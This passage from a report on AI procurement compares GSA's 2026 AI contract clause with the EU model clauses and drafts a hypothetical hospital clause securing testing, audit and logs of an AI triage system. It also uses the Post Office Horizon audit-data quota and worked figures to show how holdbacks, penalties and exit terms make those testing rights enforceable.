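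| Replacing a model | Offer the new model alongside the old for 30 days (major version) or 15 days (minor) | "Reasonable efforts" | Runs back from the day the old model goes |
| Harmful changes | Report the change and its effects within seven days | Firm | When the provider identifies the change |
| Agents' actions | Supply a summary of the steps the system recorded | Firm for what the system already records, best efforts for missing functions | For missing functions, at the award of the contract |
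| Retirement of an outside developer's model | Pass on the notice within five business days and give access to the successor | Notice is firm, access takes best efforts | When the provider receives the developer's notice |
| Subcontractors | Bind those that handle government data, and report material violations within 72 hours | Firm, but vetting them takes best efforts | At the violation |
| Conflicting online terms | Follow the clause instead | Firm | No deadline |

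The right to test covers bias, truthfulness, safety and any other factor the government chooses, so an agency doesn't have to predict every fault when it signs. The weak point is the tools, because an agency that wants to submit thousands of questions needs an interface that accepts them. A provider could agree to the tests in principle and still say its engineers had not found a safe way to run them.

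Buyers and vendors may disagree about what the buyer can test during the evaluation window. A vendor might offer the new model through a bare test page, without the prompts, filters and record connections that hospital staff would use. Zava advises buyers to ask when the window starts and which endpoint (the address to which software sends its requests) they can use during it. The window is also half as long for updates labeled "minor". GSA's first draft defined neither "major" nor "minor", and a version numbered as a minor update could still rank elderly patients' letters worse.

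The seven-day notice is firm, but it comes after the change, and the seven days start only when the provider identifies the harm. A provider that never measures how its system treats elderly patients has nothing to report. A buyer can reduce this problem by also requiring the provider to run agreed tests on every new version. The final wording applies to a "material change that materially increases" bias, weakens safeguards or degrades performance, so a provider can argue that either the change or its effect was too small to count.

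For AI agents, the summary covers intermediate actions, the choice of model for each step, the sources the system retrieved and any access by human reviewers. Buyers get it through a documented API. Under the clause, the summary is "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning". The provider only has to cover functions that the system performs and records, so a short summary can comply if the system records little. If a required capability doesn't exist when the contract is awarded, the provider must try to develop it and offer an interim means. The hospital group could settle what the summary must include by listing in the contract the fields it needs.

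The flow-down duty applies only to subcontractors that handle government data. Nvidia had argued for this during the consultation: "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship." That rule is sensible for protecting data but works less well for safety evidence, which the model's developer usually holds. If a cloud company runs a developer's model on its own servers, the developer may never handle government data, even though its staff ran the safety tests and know when they plan to retire the model. A buyer that wants this evidence should name the developer in its flow-down clause, whether or not the developer handles government data.

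The rule on conflicting terms overrides any ban on automated testing in the provider's own website terms, but it can't bind a company that never agreed to it. The first draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), was written to override the terms of any "Service Provider", defined as a company not party to the contract. A developer outside the contract could still suspend an account for heavy automated use.

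### What "best efforts" and "reasonable efforts" mean

Lawyers commonly treat "best efforts" as the stronger promise, but American courts have not done so consistently. In *Akorn v. Fresenius* (2018), a merger dispute, the Delaware Court of Chancery noted that past cases gave little support to deal lawyers' ranking of efforts clauses. A year earlier, the Delaware Supreme Court had read two differently worded efforts clauses as both requiring all reasonable steps. Courts elsewhere may rule differently, and federal contracts follow their own law. A hospital shouldn't concede much to replace one phrase with the other.

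A provider that ignored a request to test would probably be in breach under either phrase. A provider that makes some effort and then cites cost, staff time or risk to the service is harder to deal with, because the buyer can't easily check these reasons. The provider might also argue that access is unreasonable because the results could drive away other customers (the loss earlier called L). A court might reject that argument, but the hospital group would have to sue to find out, and would be locked in while it waited. The contract can rule out this argument by stating that unfavourable results are no reason to refuse or delay a test.

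Efforts wording makes more sense in GSA's clause than it would in the hospital's. GSA is writing for many products, and nobody can know in advance whether each has an interface suited to automated tests. The hospital group is buying one product and will have tried its interface during the pilot, so the provider can promise a working test account instead of an effort to supply one.

Some tasks depend on other companies, and for those the contract can specify the steps the provider will take. For example, the provider could promise to send the group's question to the model's developer within two working days and to forward the reply. Either side can check whether the provider did this.

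### What GSA won and gave up

GSA published its first draft in March 2026 and a revised one on 17 June. It held a public listening session in July, received more than 75 written comments by early August and released the final text at the end of September.

| Term | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance by the contractor's AI suppliers | Contractor is responsible for it | Contractor must show due diligence, by flow-down or signed attestation | Contractor makes best efforts to vet suppliers, and binds those that handle government data |
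| Contractor's own violations | No duty to report them | Report any known violation within 72 hours | Report material violations within 72 hours |
| Access to old and new models together | Reasonable effort | Reasonable efforts | Reasonable efforts |
| Notice of harmful changes | Within seven days | Within seven days | Within seven days, for material changes |
| Suspending use of the system | Until the contractor fixes the problem | Until the contractor fixes the problem | At any time |
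| Contractor's liability for removing the system after some terminations | No cap | A percentage that each contracting officer fills in | Up to 25 per cent of the affected order |

GSA's biggest concession was on suppliers. Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause* gives the example of a 200-person company that sells a document tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. Under the March draft, the company would have vouched for its AI supplier's compliance while bound by a click-through agreement it couldn't negotiate.

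The June draft softened this duty, but not enough for sellers. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, a trade group for companies that sell to the government, said in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) that a contractor using someone else's model has "no contractual leverage to compel advance notice from the model developer". It wanted contractors to be able to rely on certificates and documents that developers already publish. Will reported in August that Palantir had called the idea that a platform provider could answer for models it doesn't control "a fundamentally flawed and irrational assumption".

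These companies gain from lighter duties, but their objection has some force, since a small company can't make a large developer cooperate. Still, a firm duty would give contractors a reason to choose developers that cooperate, because contractors would be liable for their suppliers. Under the final clause, a contractor may only need to ask and, if refused, keep a record of the refusal.

The March draft also said that the contractor "must provide" testing tools and interfaces, but the final text asks only for best efforts. For the evaluation window, GSA asked only for reasonable effort even in its first draft. That draft also let an agency and a contractor revise the paragraph on model changes for a particular order, though not the paragraph on the government's tests. A provider could therefore have tried to bargain the window away one agency at a time.

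GSA kept its right to test the live system against its own benchmarks and widened its right to suspend. It also kept the seven-day notice for material changes as a firm requirement, although the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement had asked for a reasonable-efforts standard there too. GSA told Will that its revisions were meant "to reduce duplicative compliance burdens, clarify definitions and contractor obligations" and make the clause more commercially workable.

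The June draft let the government keep its test data and methods secret unless it used them to terminate a contract. The Association for Competitive Technology (2026), which represents small software firms, objected that companies would raise their prices to cover the risk of failing a test they couldn't see. It asked for a general description of the tests at signing and a fixed time to correct faults, but accepted that publishing the exact questions would let companies build their models to pass them. The hospital group can adopt this compromise by telling bidders which ranking errors it will count and what error rate it will accept, while keeping its test letters private.

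The same association criticised the June definition of a material change, which covered any modification that "could affect the trustworthiness, security, or operational integrity" of the contract. It pointed out that modern software may change hundreds of times a day, often automatically, and that a contracting officer would learn little from so many reports. The hospital group can avoid this by naming the parts whose changes require notice, such as the model, prompts and filters, so that adding a server would not.

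According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), the June draft added that contractors don't have to disclose source code, model weights or trade secrets. The hospital group usually doesn't need the source code or weights. But a provider might call its test results or incident records trade secrets, so the contract should let the provider share these in confidence but not withhold them.

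Other disputed terms were not mainly about safety. The March draft banned foreign AI, gave the government a licence to use systems for "any lawful Government purpose" and required models to follow "unbiased AI principles", which a 2025 executive order makes a condition of federal purchases. Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements* notes that the June draft limited the licence to the work in the contract. That draft also replaced the ban on foreign AI with a duty to maximise use of American-controlled models. The final clause dropped most of the language on unbiased AI but still lets agencies test for "unsolicited ideological content".

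Will (2026), in *'Hallelujah': Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*, quotes Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, who supported testing for bias but thought "ideological" could mean very different things to different people. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology said the final text of the clause left less room for political use than the drafts had.

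### The EU's model clauses

European public buyers can use the EU's voluntary model contractual clauses for AI procurement. A network of public buyers and procurement experts, supported by the European Commission, updated the clauses in March 2025. The full version is for systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk, and a lighter version is for other systems.

| Subject | EU model clauses (full version) | GSA clause |
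|---|---|---|
| Audit | The buyer, or someone acting for it, can check whether the supplier complies | The buyer can run automated tests on the live system |
| Documentation | The supplier provides technical documentation and instructions for use, and keeps them up to date | Both drafts asked for "existing commercial documentation" |
| Changes | Duties depend largely on whether a change is a "substantial modification" | Notice of harmful material changes, and an evaluation window |

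The EU clauses are stronger on documents and audits. A compliance audit can examine a supplier's procedures and records, which benchmarks can't. A duty to provide documentation also goes further than a request for existing papers, because a provider that has no papers can meet the request without handing anything over.

The EU clauses are weaker on model changes. A substantial modification is, roughly, one that affects whether the system meets the requirements or changes its intended purpose. After an update, the system could rank some letters worse without the two sides agreeing that the change was substantial, and the clauses set no minimum number of days for running the old and new models together. They also leave payment and liability to the main contract. The hospital group would do best to combine the EU's approach to audits and documents with GSA's tests and evaluation window.

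### When the developer retires the model

A vendor can't promise more time than its model's developer allows. On 30 September 2026, Anthropic gave developers 61 days' notice that it would retire a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November, and recommended Sonnet 5.5 in its place, according to Zava.

Suppose the hospital group's vendor had built its ranking system on the retiring version. Under GSA's wording, the vendor could wait until 7 October to tell the group, leaving 54 days before the retirement. To give the group 30 days with both versions, the vendor would have to make the new one available by 31 October. But it would first have to adapt its prompts and filters to the new model. If that took five weeks from Anthropic's notice, the product would be ready on 4 November, and the group would have only 26 days to test it.

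The group would get a shorter window than the clause describes, even though the vendor had passed on the notice as required and made an honest effort. No wording in the vendor's contract could keep the old model running after Anthropic switched it off. The group should ask each bidder how much notice its model developer guarantees, and how long the bidder took to adapt its product the last time a model was retired.

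Model retirements will probably be routine over a three-year contract. The retiring version was dated 29 September 2025 in its name, so it lasted about 14 months. If the group started with a new model and each one lasted that long, it would have to replace its model twice before the contract ended.

Test software can also disappear. OpenAI had scheduled its Evals service, which customers used to test models, to close on the same day as Anthropic's retirement. A customer that kept its tests there would have had to move them in the same weeks it needed them. The group should keep its letters and scoring rules on its own computers.

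### A clause for the hospital group

The following clause, like the purchase, is hypothetical, and a lawyer would have to adapt it to the rest of the contract. It covers everything on the high-risk evidence list chosen earlier except the model's internals.

1. The Live System is the product as the Group's staff use it, including its model, prompts, filters and data connections. The Group may test the Live System at any time by automated means, with up to 5,000 letters a day, through an account that the Provider opens before signature.
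2. The Provider may postpone a test only to protect the security or stability of the service. It must explain its reasons in writing within two working days and allow the test within ten working days of the request. Unfavourable results are not a reason to refuse, postpone or limit a test.
3. The Provider must give 45 days' written notice before anyone changes the model, prompts, filters or data connections. For the last 30 of those days, the Group may test the complete new version while the old one stays in service. The Provider may make an urgent security change at once if it gives notice within 24 hours.
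4. If an outside developer retires a model, the Provider must forward the developer's notice within two working days. It must then let the Group test the complete new version for 30 days before the retirement, or for half the developer's notice period if that is shorter.
5. For each letter, the Provider must record the version of every component, the patient records consulted, the rank assigned and any action taken. The Group may export these records at any time.
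6. Once a year, and after any serious fault, an independent auditor whom the Group chooses may inspect the Live System and the Provider's test and incident records. The Provider may require confidentiality but may not withhold these records as trade secrets. The auditor may report what it could not see. The Group may share its findings about faults with regulators and other customers.
7. The Provider must attach the signed consent of every supplier whose agreement these rights require. The Group may enforce that consent directly. A supplier's refusal does not excuse the Provider.
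8. This clause overrides any conflicting terms, including online terms that change later. The Provider must not suspend the live service, or let a supplier suspend it, because of a test that this clause allows.

The fourth paragraph splits a short notice period between the vendor and the group. In the Anthropic example, half the period is just over 30 days, so the vendor would have to finish adapting its product by 31 October, about four days sooner than in the example.

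A drawback of the third paragraph is that the group's patients wait 45 days for any better prompt the provider finds. The group could agree to shorten the period whenever its own tests show that a new version is better.

### A silent model update

Suppose an engineer at the provider shortens a prompt eight months into the contract and tells nobody. Under GSA's wording, the seven-day period wouldn't start until the provider identified some harm, which might never happen. Under the hospital's clause, the provider would be in breach as soon as the new prompt went live without notice.

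The group still has to find out about the change. The records should show a new prompt version, if the provider labels its versions honestly. As a second check, the group can send the same 200 letters through the test account every week. If the change alters the urgency rating of one letter in 50, there is about a 98 per cent chance that at least one of the 200 ratings will change. At the token price assumed earlier, processing the letters costs about 80 cents a week. Ratings may also vary when the system hasn't changed, so the group first needs to learn how many differ in an ordinary week. A small change may then take several weeks to detect.

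The developer might also change the model without telling the vendor. Because the third paragraph says "before anyone changes", the vendor would then be in breach because of a change it didn't know about, and many vendors would refuse to sign that. A reasonable compromise would require the vendor to use a dated version of the model wherever the developer offers one, and excuse the vendor if the developer secretly changes that version.

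### A refused test

Suppose a nurse suspects that elderly patients are waiting too long, so the group asks to run its 870 letters five times each. The provider replies that the test might overload the service. With a best-efforts clause, the two sides could argue for months about what the system can handle. But the test needs 4,350 queries, which is below the daily limit the provider accepted here. The provider must therefore allow it within ten working days, whatever its reason for the delay.

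If the provider offers to run the test on a separate copy of the system instead, the group can decline, because the first paragraph gives it the right to test the Live System. The group might still accept the copy as a quick first check, since a fault found there probably exists in the live version too.

A provider that expects very damaging results could refuse outright and accept the breach of contract. The clause makes the breach easy to prove by the eleventh working day, but it doesn't get the letters tested, and the group can't credibly threaten to leave. The contract therefore needs to penalize refusal too.

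### A reseller without access

Suppose the group buys through a reseller that has no more access to the system than any other customer. The seventh paragraph should reveal this before the group signs, because the reseller won't be able to attach the developer's consent.

Many resellers will fail at this point. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement says the major model developers don't negotiate their standard terms or sign attestations for individual contracts. The buying group could choose the rival or decide which rights it can do without. If the developer's terms allow automated use, the group can still send its letters through the live product and keep its own records of the results. It would lose the audit and the incident records, and would be notified only of changes the developer announces publicly. Even if the system ran on an open-weight model, the group would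 need access to the vendor's prompts and filters to test the whole product.

A reseller might sign without the consent and hope that nobody asks for a test. The group would then have a claim against a company that can't provide the test and may be too small to pay. The clause therefore requires a document that the group can enforce against the developer.

The coalition suggested another solution, in which GSA would negotiate terms directly with model developers and publish a list of models that contractors could use. A hospital purchasing cooperative could do the same, and each hospital could then buy through any reseller that supplied a listed model.

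## Pricing, penalties and exit terms that make the right hold

The British Post Office had a contractual right to the best records kept by its computer supplier, Fujitsu, but often didn't use that right. Fujitsu ran Horizon, the accounting system that post office branches began using in 2000. When Horizon showed that money was missing, the Post Office often blamed the postmaster who ran the branch. It prosecuted postmasters and other branch workers using Horizon's figures until autumn 2013, according to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Introduction*. In April 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions and criticised "egregious" failures of disclosure and investigation, according to New Law Journal's *Post Office at fault for miscarriage of justice* (2021).

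### The Post Office's quota

Horizon's audit data recorded everything that happened in a branch, down to the keys staff pressed. Fujitsu held this data, and the Post Office had to request it.

| Period | Requests within the fixed charges | Requests beyond that |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 to 2002 | No agreed number; Fujitsu retrieved data informally | No agreed price |
| 2003 to August 2004 | 330 a year, and at most 46 a month | A higher quota, on three months' notice and at scheduled prices |
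| From September 2004 | 720 a year, for an extra £160,000 a year | Under a 2007 procedure, they waited until the next year |
| 2024 | 720 a year | £225 each |

The first row comes from Fujitsu's closing submissions to the public inquiry. The 2003 and 2004 quotas appear in the contract papers in Simpson (2008), *Audit Record Requests (Increase In Limits)*. The rule about waiting appears in a draft by Thomas (2007), *Management of the Prosecution Support Service for Audit Record Queries*. The 2024 terms come from the Post Office's lawyers, Burges Salmon and Fieldfisher, in *Letter from BSFf to Inquiry relating to process of making ARQ request* (2024).

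The £225 fee therefore doesn't show what a request cost during the prosecutions. In 2004 the Post Office bought 390 extra requests a year for £160,000, or about £410 each, and paid whether it used them or not. *First Witness Statement of Steven Michael Denham* (2024), by a former Fujitsu manager, describes a charge of £187 for each request above 100 a year between 2007 and 2009, but that charge seems to have applied to a separate quota for banking queries.

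Each request covered one branch and at most 31 days, so two years of one branch's records took 24 requests. The 2004 terms also capped the total at 15,000 days of data a year, enough to cover 20 branches for two full years each. The Post Office was then opening about 1,000 investigations a year, though it expected that most would never need the data. Fujitsu had to check fault logs and prepare witness statements for only 150 requests a year, a limit that did not rise with the quota.

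### Why the Post Office asked for so little

The quota discouraged requests. By 4 June 2004 investigators had used up their allowance for the month. In July the manager who handled the requests wrote that colleagues knew about the restrictions and "don't bother asking", according to the papers in Simpson. Some Post Office witnesses later told the inquiry that the limits made them ask for less, while others said the limits made little difference or only slowed them down.

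But the Post Office had chosen the quota itself. In the contract that took effect at the end of 2002, it accepted a cut from 500 requests to 330 without consulting its own security team, because it didn't want to pay for requests it might not use. When the quota ran short in 2004, Fujitsu took six weeks to quote a price for more. The Post Office then took nearly seven weeks to accept, while its departments argued about which department would pay.

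Fujitsu told the inquiry that the Post Office could have sought to renegotiate the limits at any time, and that the Post Office apparently never obtained audit data in eight of the cases the inquiry studied. Fujitsu has an obvious interest in blaming its customer. It also said it had found very little evidence of complaints within the Post Office, although the 2004 papers it cites contain months of them. Still, the quota can't easily explain why investigators made no request in so many cases, and several Post Office employees said they hadn't known they could ask.

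The contract is harder to blame in the case of Grant Allen, a postmaster in Cheshire. His defence asked for branch data, and Andrew Bolc, a solicitor at an outside firm acting for the Post Office, put the cost at up to £2,500. Bolc wrote that he would not pursue this "unless it became unavoidable", the Law Gazette reported. The Post Office's investigator told the inquiry that he had said cost shouldn't matter, but the defence never got the data. A court sentenced Allen in 2013 over a £13,000 shortfall, and the Court of Appeal overturned his conviction in 2022.

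The High Court took a similar view of the fees in *Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"* (Fraser, 2019), accepting that charges may have discouraged some requests but holding that they did not justify failing to consult the data in a serious dispute. The judgment describes a 2012 dispute over a bill payment of £76.09. The Post Office's everyday management data indicated that the postmaster had reversed the payment, but the audit data showed that he hadn't. At the 2024 price, an extra request would have cost three times the sum in dispute, though the fault it revealed could have affected other branches.

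The quota probably explains why investigators asked for too little, but the Post Office sometimes asked for nothing, and its own attitude explains that better. The inquiry's final report may settle the question. Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again* gave September 2026 as the earliest expected date.

### Paying for tests in advance

The hospital group should pay for its tests in advance, so that staff can run them without spending from their own budgets. In the example, access costs the provider $0.45 million, or $0.15 million a year, which the contract price can include. A schedule of prices for later tests would give the group some protection against the provider, but wouldn't stop the group from limiting tests to save money. The Post Office had such a schedule and still let its investigators run short.

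The provider needs some limit on use. A daily limit, such as the 5,000 letters in the hospital's clause, protects the service and resets each morning, so nobody has to save tests for later. An annual quota of 10,000 letters would be too small, because the group's weekly check of 200 letters would use 10,400 a year before anyone investigated a complaint.

Prepaid tests won't help if managers would rather not see the results. The Post Office was trying to recover money from people the records might have helped clear. Hospital managers have less to lose, but those who chose the system may not welcome evidence against it. The group can put its main tests on a fixed timetable, so that no test is skipped unless someone decides to skip it. It can also let its head of patient safety order extra tests without asking the people who bought the system.

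### Making refusal expensive

A provider may still break its promise if the evidence would cost it more than the breach. One remedy is a holdback, the part of the fee that the buyer keeps until the provider has delivered the promised evidence. Suppose the group pays 6 over three years and holds back 15 per cent. A provider that refuses all access loses 0.9. One that complies spends 0.45 to do so and loses L in business elsewhere because of the evidence, so it complies only if L is below 0.45.

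This resembles a contract that Nöldeke and Schmidt (1995) analysed in *Option Contracts and Renegotiation*. In their model, the seller chooses whether to deliver, and the buyer pays less if it doesn't. If the two sides set the difference between the two payments correctly at the start, each has good reason to invest in the relationship even though they may renegotiate later. A court only has to establish whether the seller delivered, not what the delivery was worth.

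It is harder to confirm delivery of evidence than of most goods. In May 2004 Fujitsu told the Post Office that records it had supplied for one branch had gaps on ten of 31 days because of an operator's mistake. By mid-June it had found incomplete records for several more branches, and the Post Office had already won a conviction in one of those cases. The hospital group should release the money only after someone has checked that the logs cover every day and every letter.

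A holdback also lets the group learn something from a refusal. A provider that gives up 0.9 to avoid tests costing 0.45 probably expects the results to cost it at least another 0.45.

The holdback is weaker if the group releases it in yearly instalments of 0.3. A provider that refused only in the third year would lose 0.3 and save 0.15 in costs, so it would comply only if L was below 0.15. Keeping the whole 0.9 until the last test would raise that limit to 0.75. At 8 per cent interest, the longer wait would cost the provider about 0.07, which it would presumably add to its price.

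The contract can also set fixed damages, a sum the provider owes if it refuses access. The group values access at 1.5, so 1.5 is a natural amount. The next table assumes the provider refuses all access for three years.

| Penalty | Loss from refusing, $ million | Provider complies if L is below |
|---|---|---|
| Holdback of 15 per cent | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| Fixed damages equal to the group's loss | 1.5 | 1.05 |
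| Both in full | 2.4 | 1.95 |

Damages that only compensate the group stop securing tests when L reaches 1.05. Above that value, the group also could not have bought access after integration. Such damages therefore save the group money but don't secure tests in the most worrying cases, where L is between 1.05 and 1.95. They are too small for those cases because they leave out patients at other hospitals.

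A court may not enforce a larger penalty. American courts generally refuse to enforce a fixed sum far above a reasonable estimate of the buyer's loss, and might also deduct the holdback from the damages. English law has been more flexible since the UK Supreme Court's decision in *Cavendish v Makdessi* (2015), under which courts consider whether the sum is out of all proportion to a legitimate interest. A hospital could argue that its interest in patient safety justifies a figure above 1.5, but it can't be sure of winning.

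Escrow can give a buyer some evidence even if the provider refuses a test. Software buyers have long had a neutral company hold the source code in case a supplier goes bankrupt. The hospital's provider could deposit its logs, test reports, prompts and incident records every month, and the escrow company would release them if the provider missed a test deadline. The group would still need the live system to test it on its own letters. A vendor that rents its model from another company can't deposit the model, and a copy would be of little use without the computers and engineers to run it. Someone should check once a year that the deposit is complete.

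### While a dispute lasts

A provider can also delay in the hope that the group will give up. *Renegotiation Design with Unverifiable Information* (Aghion, Dewatripont and Rey, 1994) shows how a contract can shape such bargaining in advance. The contract can set default terms that a court will enforce if talks fail, and it can give one side the bargaining power, for example by requiring the other to leave a deposit that earns no interest until they agree. In the model, the default terms encourage one side to invest, and the bargaining power encourages the other.

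The hospital group's contract should by default require the provider to keep the service running at the agreed price and allow the tests during any dispute. The holdback can serve as the deposit, because delay then costs the provider money and the group nothing. A court may take months to order a test, so the contract should let an independent expert decide within days whether the provider had a valid security reason to postpone it.

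Like Nöldeke and Schmidt's model, this one includes only the buyer and the seller, who know each other's gains and losses. Its solution is efficient for those two, so the group could still sell its access right whenever L exceeded 1.05.

### Making it possible to leave

Exit terms can restore the group's threat to leave. *Building Exit Rights and Portability into AI Deals*, from the law firm Morgan Lewis, recommends several, including a defined transition period, preset rates for migration work, and help for the replacement vendor. It notes that a customer often can't take the model itself, and suggests requiring the provider to hand over prompts, training examples, test sets, logs and settings instead. The advice comes from lawyers who draft such contracts, and it includes no figures on how well the terms work.

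The next table applies such terms to the hospital group's switching cost, again with invented amounts. The terms would take effect if the provider hadn't allowed a test by the eleventh working day after a request.

| Exit term | What it saves the group | Saving | Switching cost left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 0 | 4.0 |
| No remaining minimum payments or lost discounts | Committed spending and bundling | 0.4 | 3.6 |
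| Portability | Some of the work on integration, prompts, fine-tuning and tests | 0.7 | 2.9 |
| Second provider kept ready | Security approval and half the time running both systems | 0.7 | 2.2 |
| Provider-paid transition | The rest of the time running both, and 0.9 towards other work | 1.2 | 1.0 |

With a full three-year term ahead of it, the group would now lose 1.3 by leaving (1.0 in switching costs and 0.3 in quality) and gain access worth 1.5, so its threat to leave is credible again. All four terms were needed to achieve this. Portability, the most obvious remedy for lock-in, removes less than a fifth of the cost here, because the group would still have to retrain staff and redo most of the integration work.

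The threat is weaker in the middle of a contract. With two years left, the rival's access would be worth 1.0 to the group, but leaving would cost 1.2 (1.0 for switching and 0.2 in quality), so the group would lose 0.2 by carrying out the threat. Before the switching cost, the group gains 0.4 from leaving for each year that remains, so leaving is worthwhile only if the switching cost is below 1.2 with three years left, 0.8 with two and 0.4 with one.

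If the provider paid 1.5 towards the transition instead of 1.2, the switching cost would fall to 0.7 and the threat would work with two years left. This term makes leaving cheaper for the group and more expensive for the provider, so the provider will resist it. The provider may also dispute whether it refused a test, so the trigger has to be something both sides can check, such as a missed deadline.

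The group has to pay a second provider even if it never leaves the first. The second provider might charge 0.1 a year to keep its security approval current and rank a sample of old letters each month. That fee also covers a regular comparison of the two systems, which may reveal faults in either. A small clinic could skip the standby contract and just keep its test letters in a form any system can read.

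### Short terms and the provider's investment

A shorter contract would let the group stop paying sooner, but a provider that expects to lose the business will spend less on it. Suppose the provider's three-year costs, excluding access, are 3.6, and half of that is spent before launch. After one year it has received 2 and spent 2.4, so it would risk losing 0.4 if the group could leave freely then. It might respond by raising its price, connecting the system to fewer of the hospital's records or putting off building test tools.

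The group could sign for one year with an option to extend twice, each time for a year at the same price and access terms. To protect the provider's investment, the group would pay 0.4 if it left after the first year for its own reasons, but nothing if the provider had refused a test. After two years the provider would have received 4 and spent 3.0, so it would no longer need this protection.

Only the buyer should hold the option to extend, because an extension that needs both sides' agreement would not fix the price or the tests. The break payment keeps the provider willing to invest without weakening the group's position in a dispute over evidence.

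Fixed terms are also risky for the provider, because its costs may rise. The contract could tie the price to a published index, or let the provider pass on increases in what the model's developer charges, as long as neither option lets the provider reduce access.

### A calendar for tests and renewal

With a switching cost of 1.0, the group can't credibly threaten to leave after the first year, but it can again when it is about to commit to another three years. It must therefore rely mainly on the holdback mid-contract and on its exit terms at renewal. To use them, it must know whether the system works while there is still time to replace it.

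The dates depend on how long it takes to switch providers. If the group needs two months to sign with its second provider and six to run both systems, it has to decide eight months before the contract ends. It also needs about four months before the decision for a full test, an audit and any repairs.

| Month | What the group does | What follows if the provider doesn't cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| Before launch | Runs the full test on the live system | The group doesn't launch |
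| Every week | Sends the same 200 letters | The group investigates changes and missing records |
| 12 | Repeats the full test, and the auditor visits | The group keeps the holdback and may leave without a break payment |
| 24 | Tests and audits again, and asks both providers for renewal prices | The group prepares its second provider |
| 27 | Checks repairs and missing evidence | The group doesn't extend beyond month 36 |
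| 28 | Chooses its provider for the next term | The group signs with the second provider |
| 30 | Starts running both systems, if it is moving | The provider pays for the transition |
| 36 | Exports its logs and checks them | The group keeps the holdback until they are complete |

The group also runs its tests during the evaluation window before every model change. With one-year options, it would extend the contract at months 12 and 24 unless the tests had gone badly, and use month 28 to settle the next three years.

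Many contracts renew automatically unless the customer gives notice, often 90 days before the end. If the hospital group waited until then, in month 33, a six-month move would last until month 39. It should remove the automatic renewal and secure the right to continue for up to six months after the contract ends, at the same price and with the same tests. Without a second provider, it might need another six months for a tender and would have to decide by month 22. In that case, it could bring the second year's tests forward to month 18.

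This calendar also makes the "no test, no renewal" rule that Kim and Kesari recommended somewhat more credible. A hospital that first asks for the test in month 35 will probably renew whatever happens, and the provider can predict that.

### When the buyer waives the penalty

Good terms may fail because the buyer doesn't enforce them. If the provider refuses a test in the second year and suggests that a payment dispute might delay its next update, the manager responsible for the system may prefer to release the holdback rather than risk a delay, because clinicians depend on the system. Minutes from 2017, quoted by Fraser, show the same weakness at the Post Office, whose executives expected hard negotiations with Fujitsu because they did "not hold the power".

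This objection applies most strongly to penalties that the buyer has to pursue. The buyer must send a demand and perhaps sue to collect damages, and must rebuild part of its work to leave the provider. With a holdback, the buyer already has the money and can keep it by doing nothing, so the provider would have to make the case for payment.

The contract should forbid the provider to suspend or slow the service because a payment is withheld. Inside the hospital, the head of patient safety should approve any release of withheld money, and anyone who wants to waive a penalty should have to explain why to the board in writing. Smaller penalties for short delays would also help, since few managers will withhold 0.9 over a test that is a week late. The group could keep 0.1 after the first missed deadline and the rest after two months.

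A direct offer of money is harder to guard against. If L is 1.4, the provider could offer the group 1.7 to give up its right, just as it could before signing, even with the full penalties of 2.4 in force. The two sides can usually agree to cancel a promise they made only to each other, whatever the original contract says. A group that doubts its own resolve could buy through a cooperative and make the cooperative's consent a condition of any such change. The other members, whose patients benefit from the tests, would then have a say.

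Penalties can give a hospital a reason to prefer that the provider refuse testing. If the provider owes the hospital 1.5 for refusing tests that the hospital values at 1.5, a finance director with a deficit may prefer the money. The group can remove this temptation by committing any money it keeps to checking letters by hand. If a nurse takes ten minutes to read a letter and costs $60 an hour, a holdback of $0.3 million a year would pay for checking 30,000 letters, starting with those about elderly patients.
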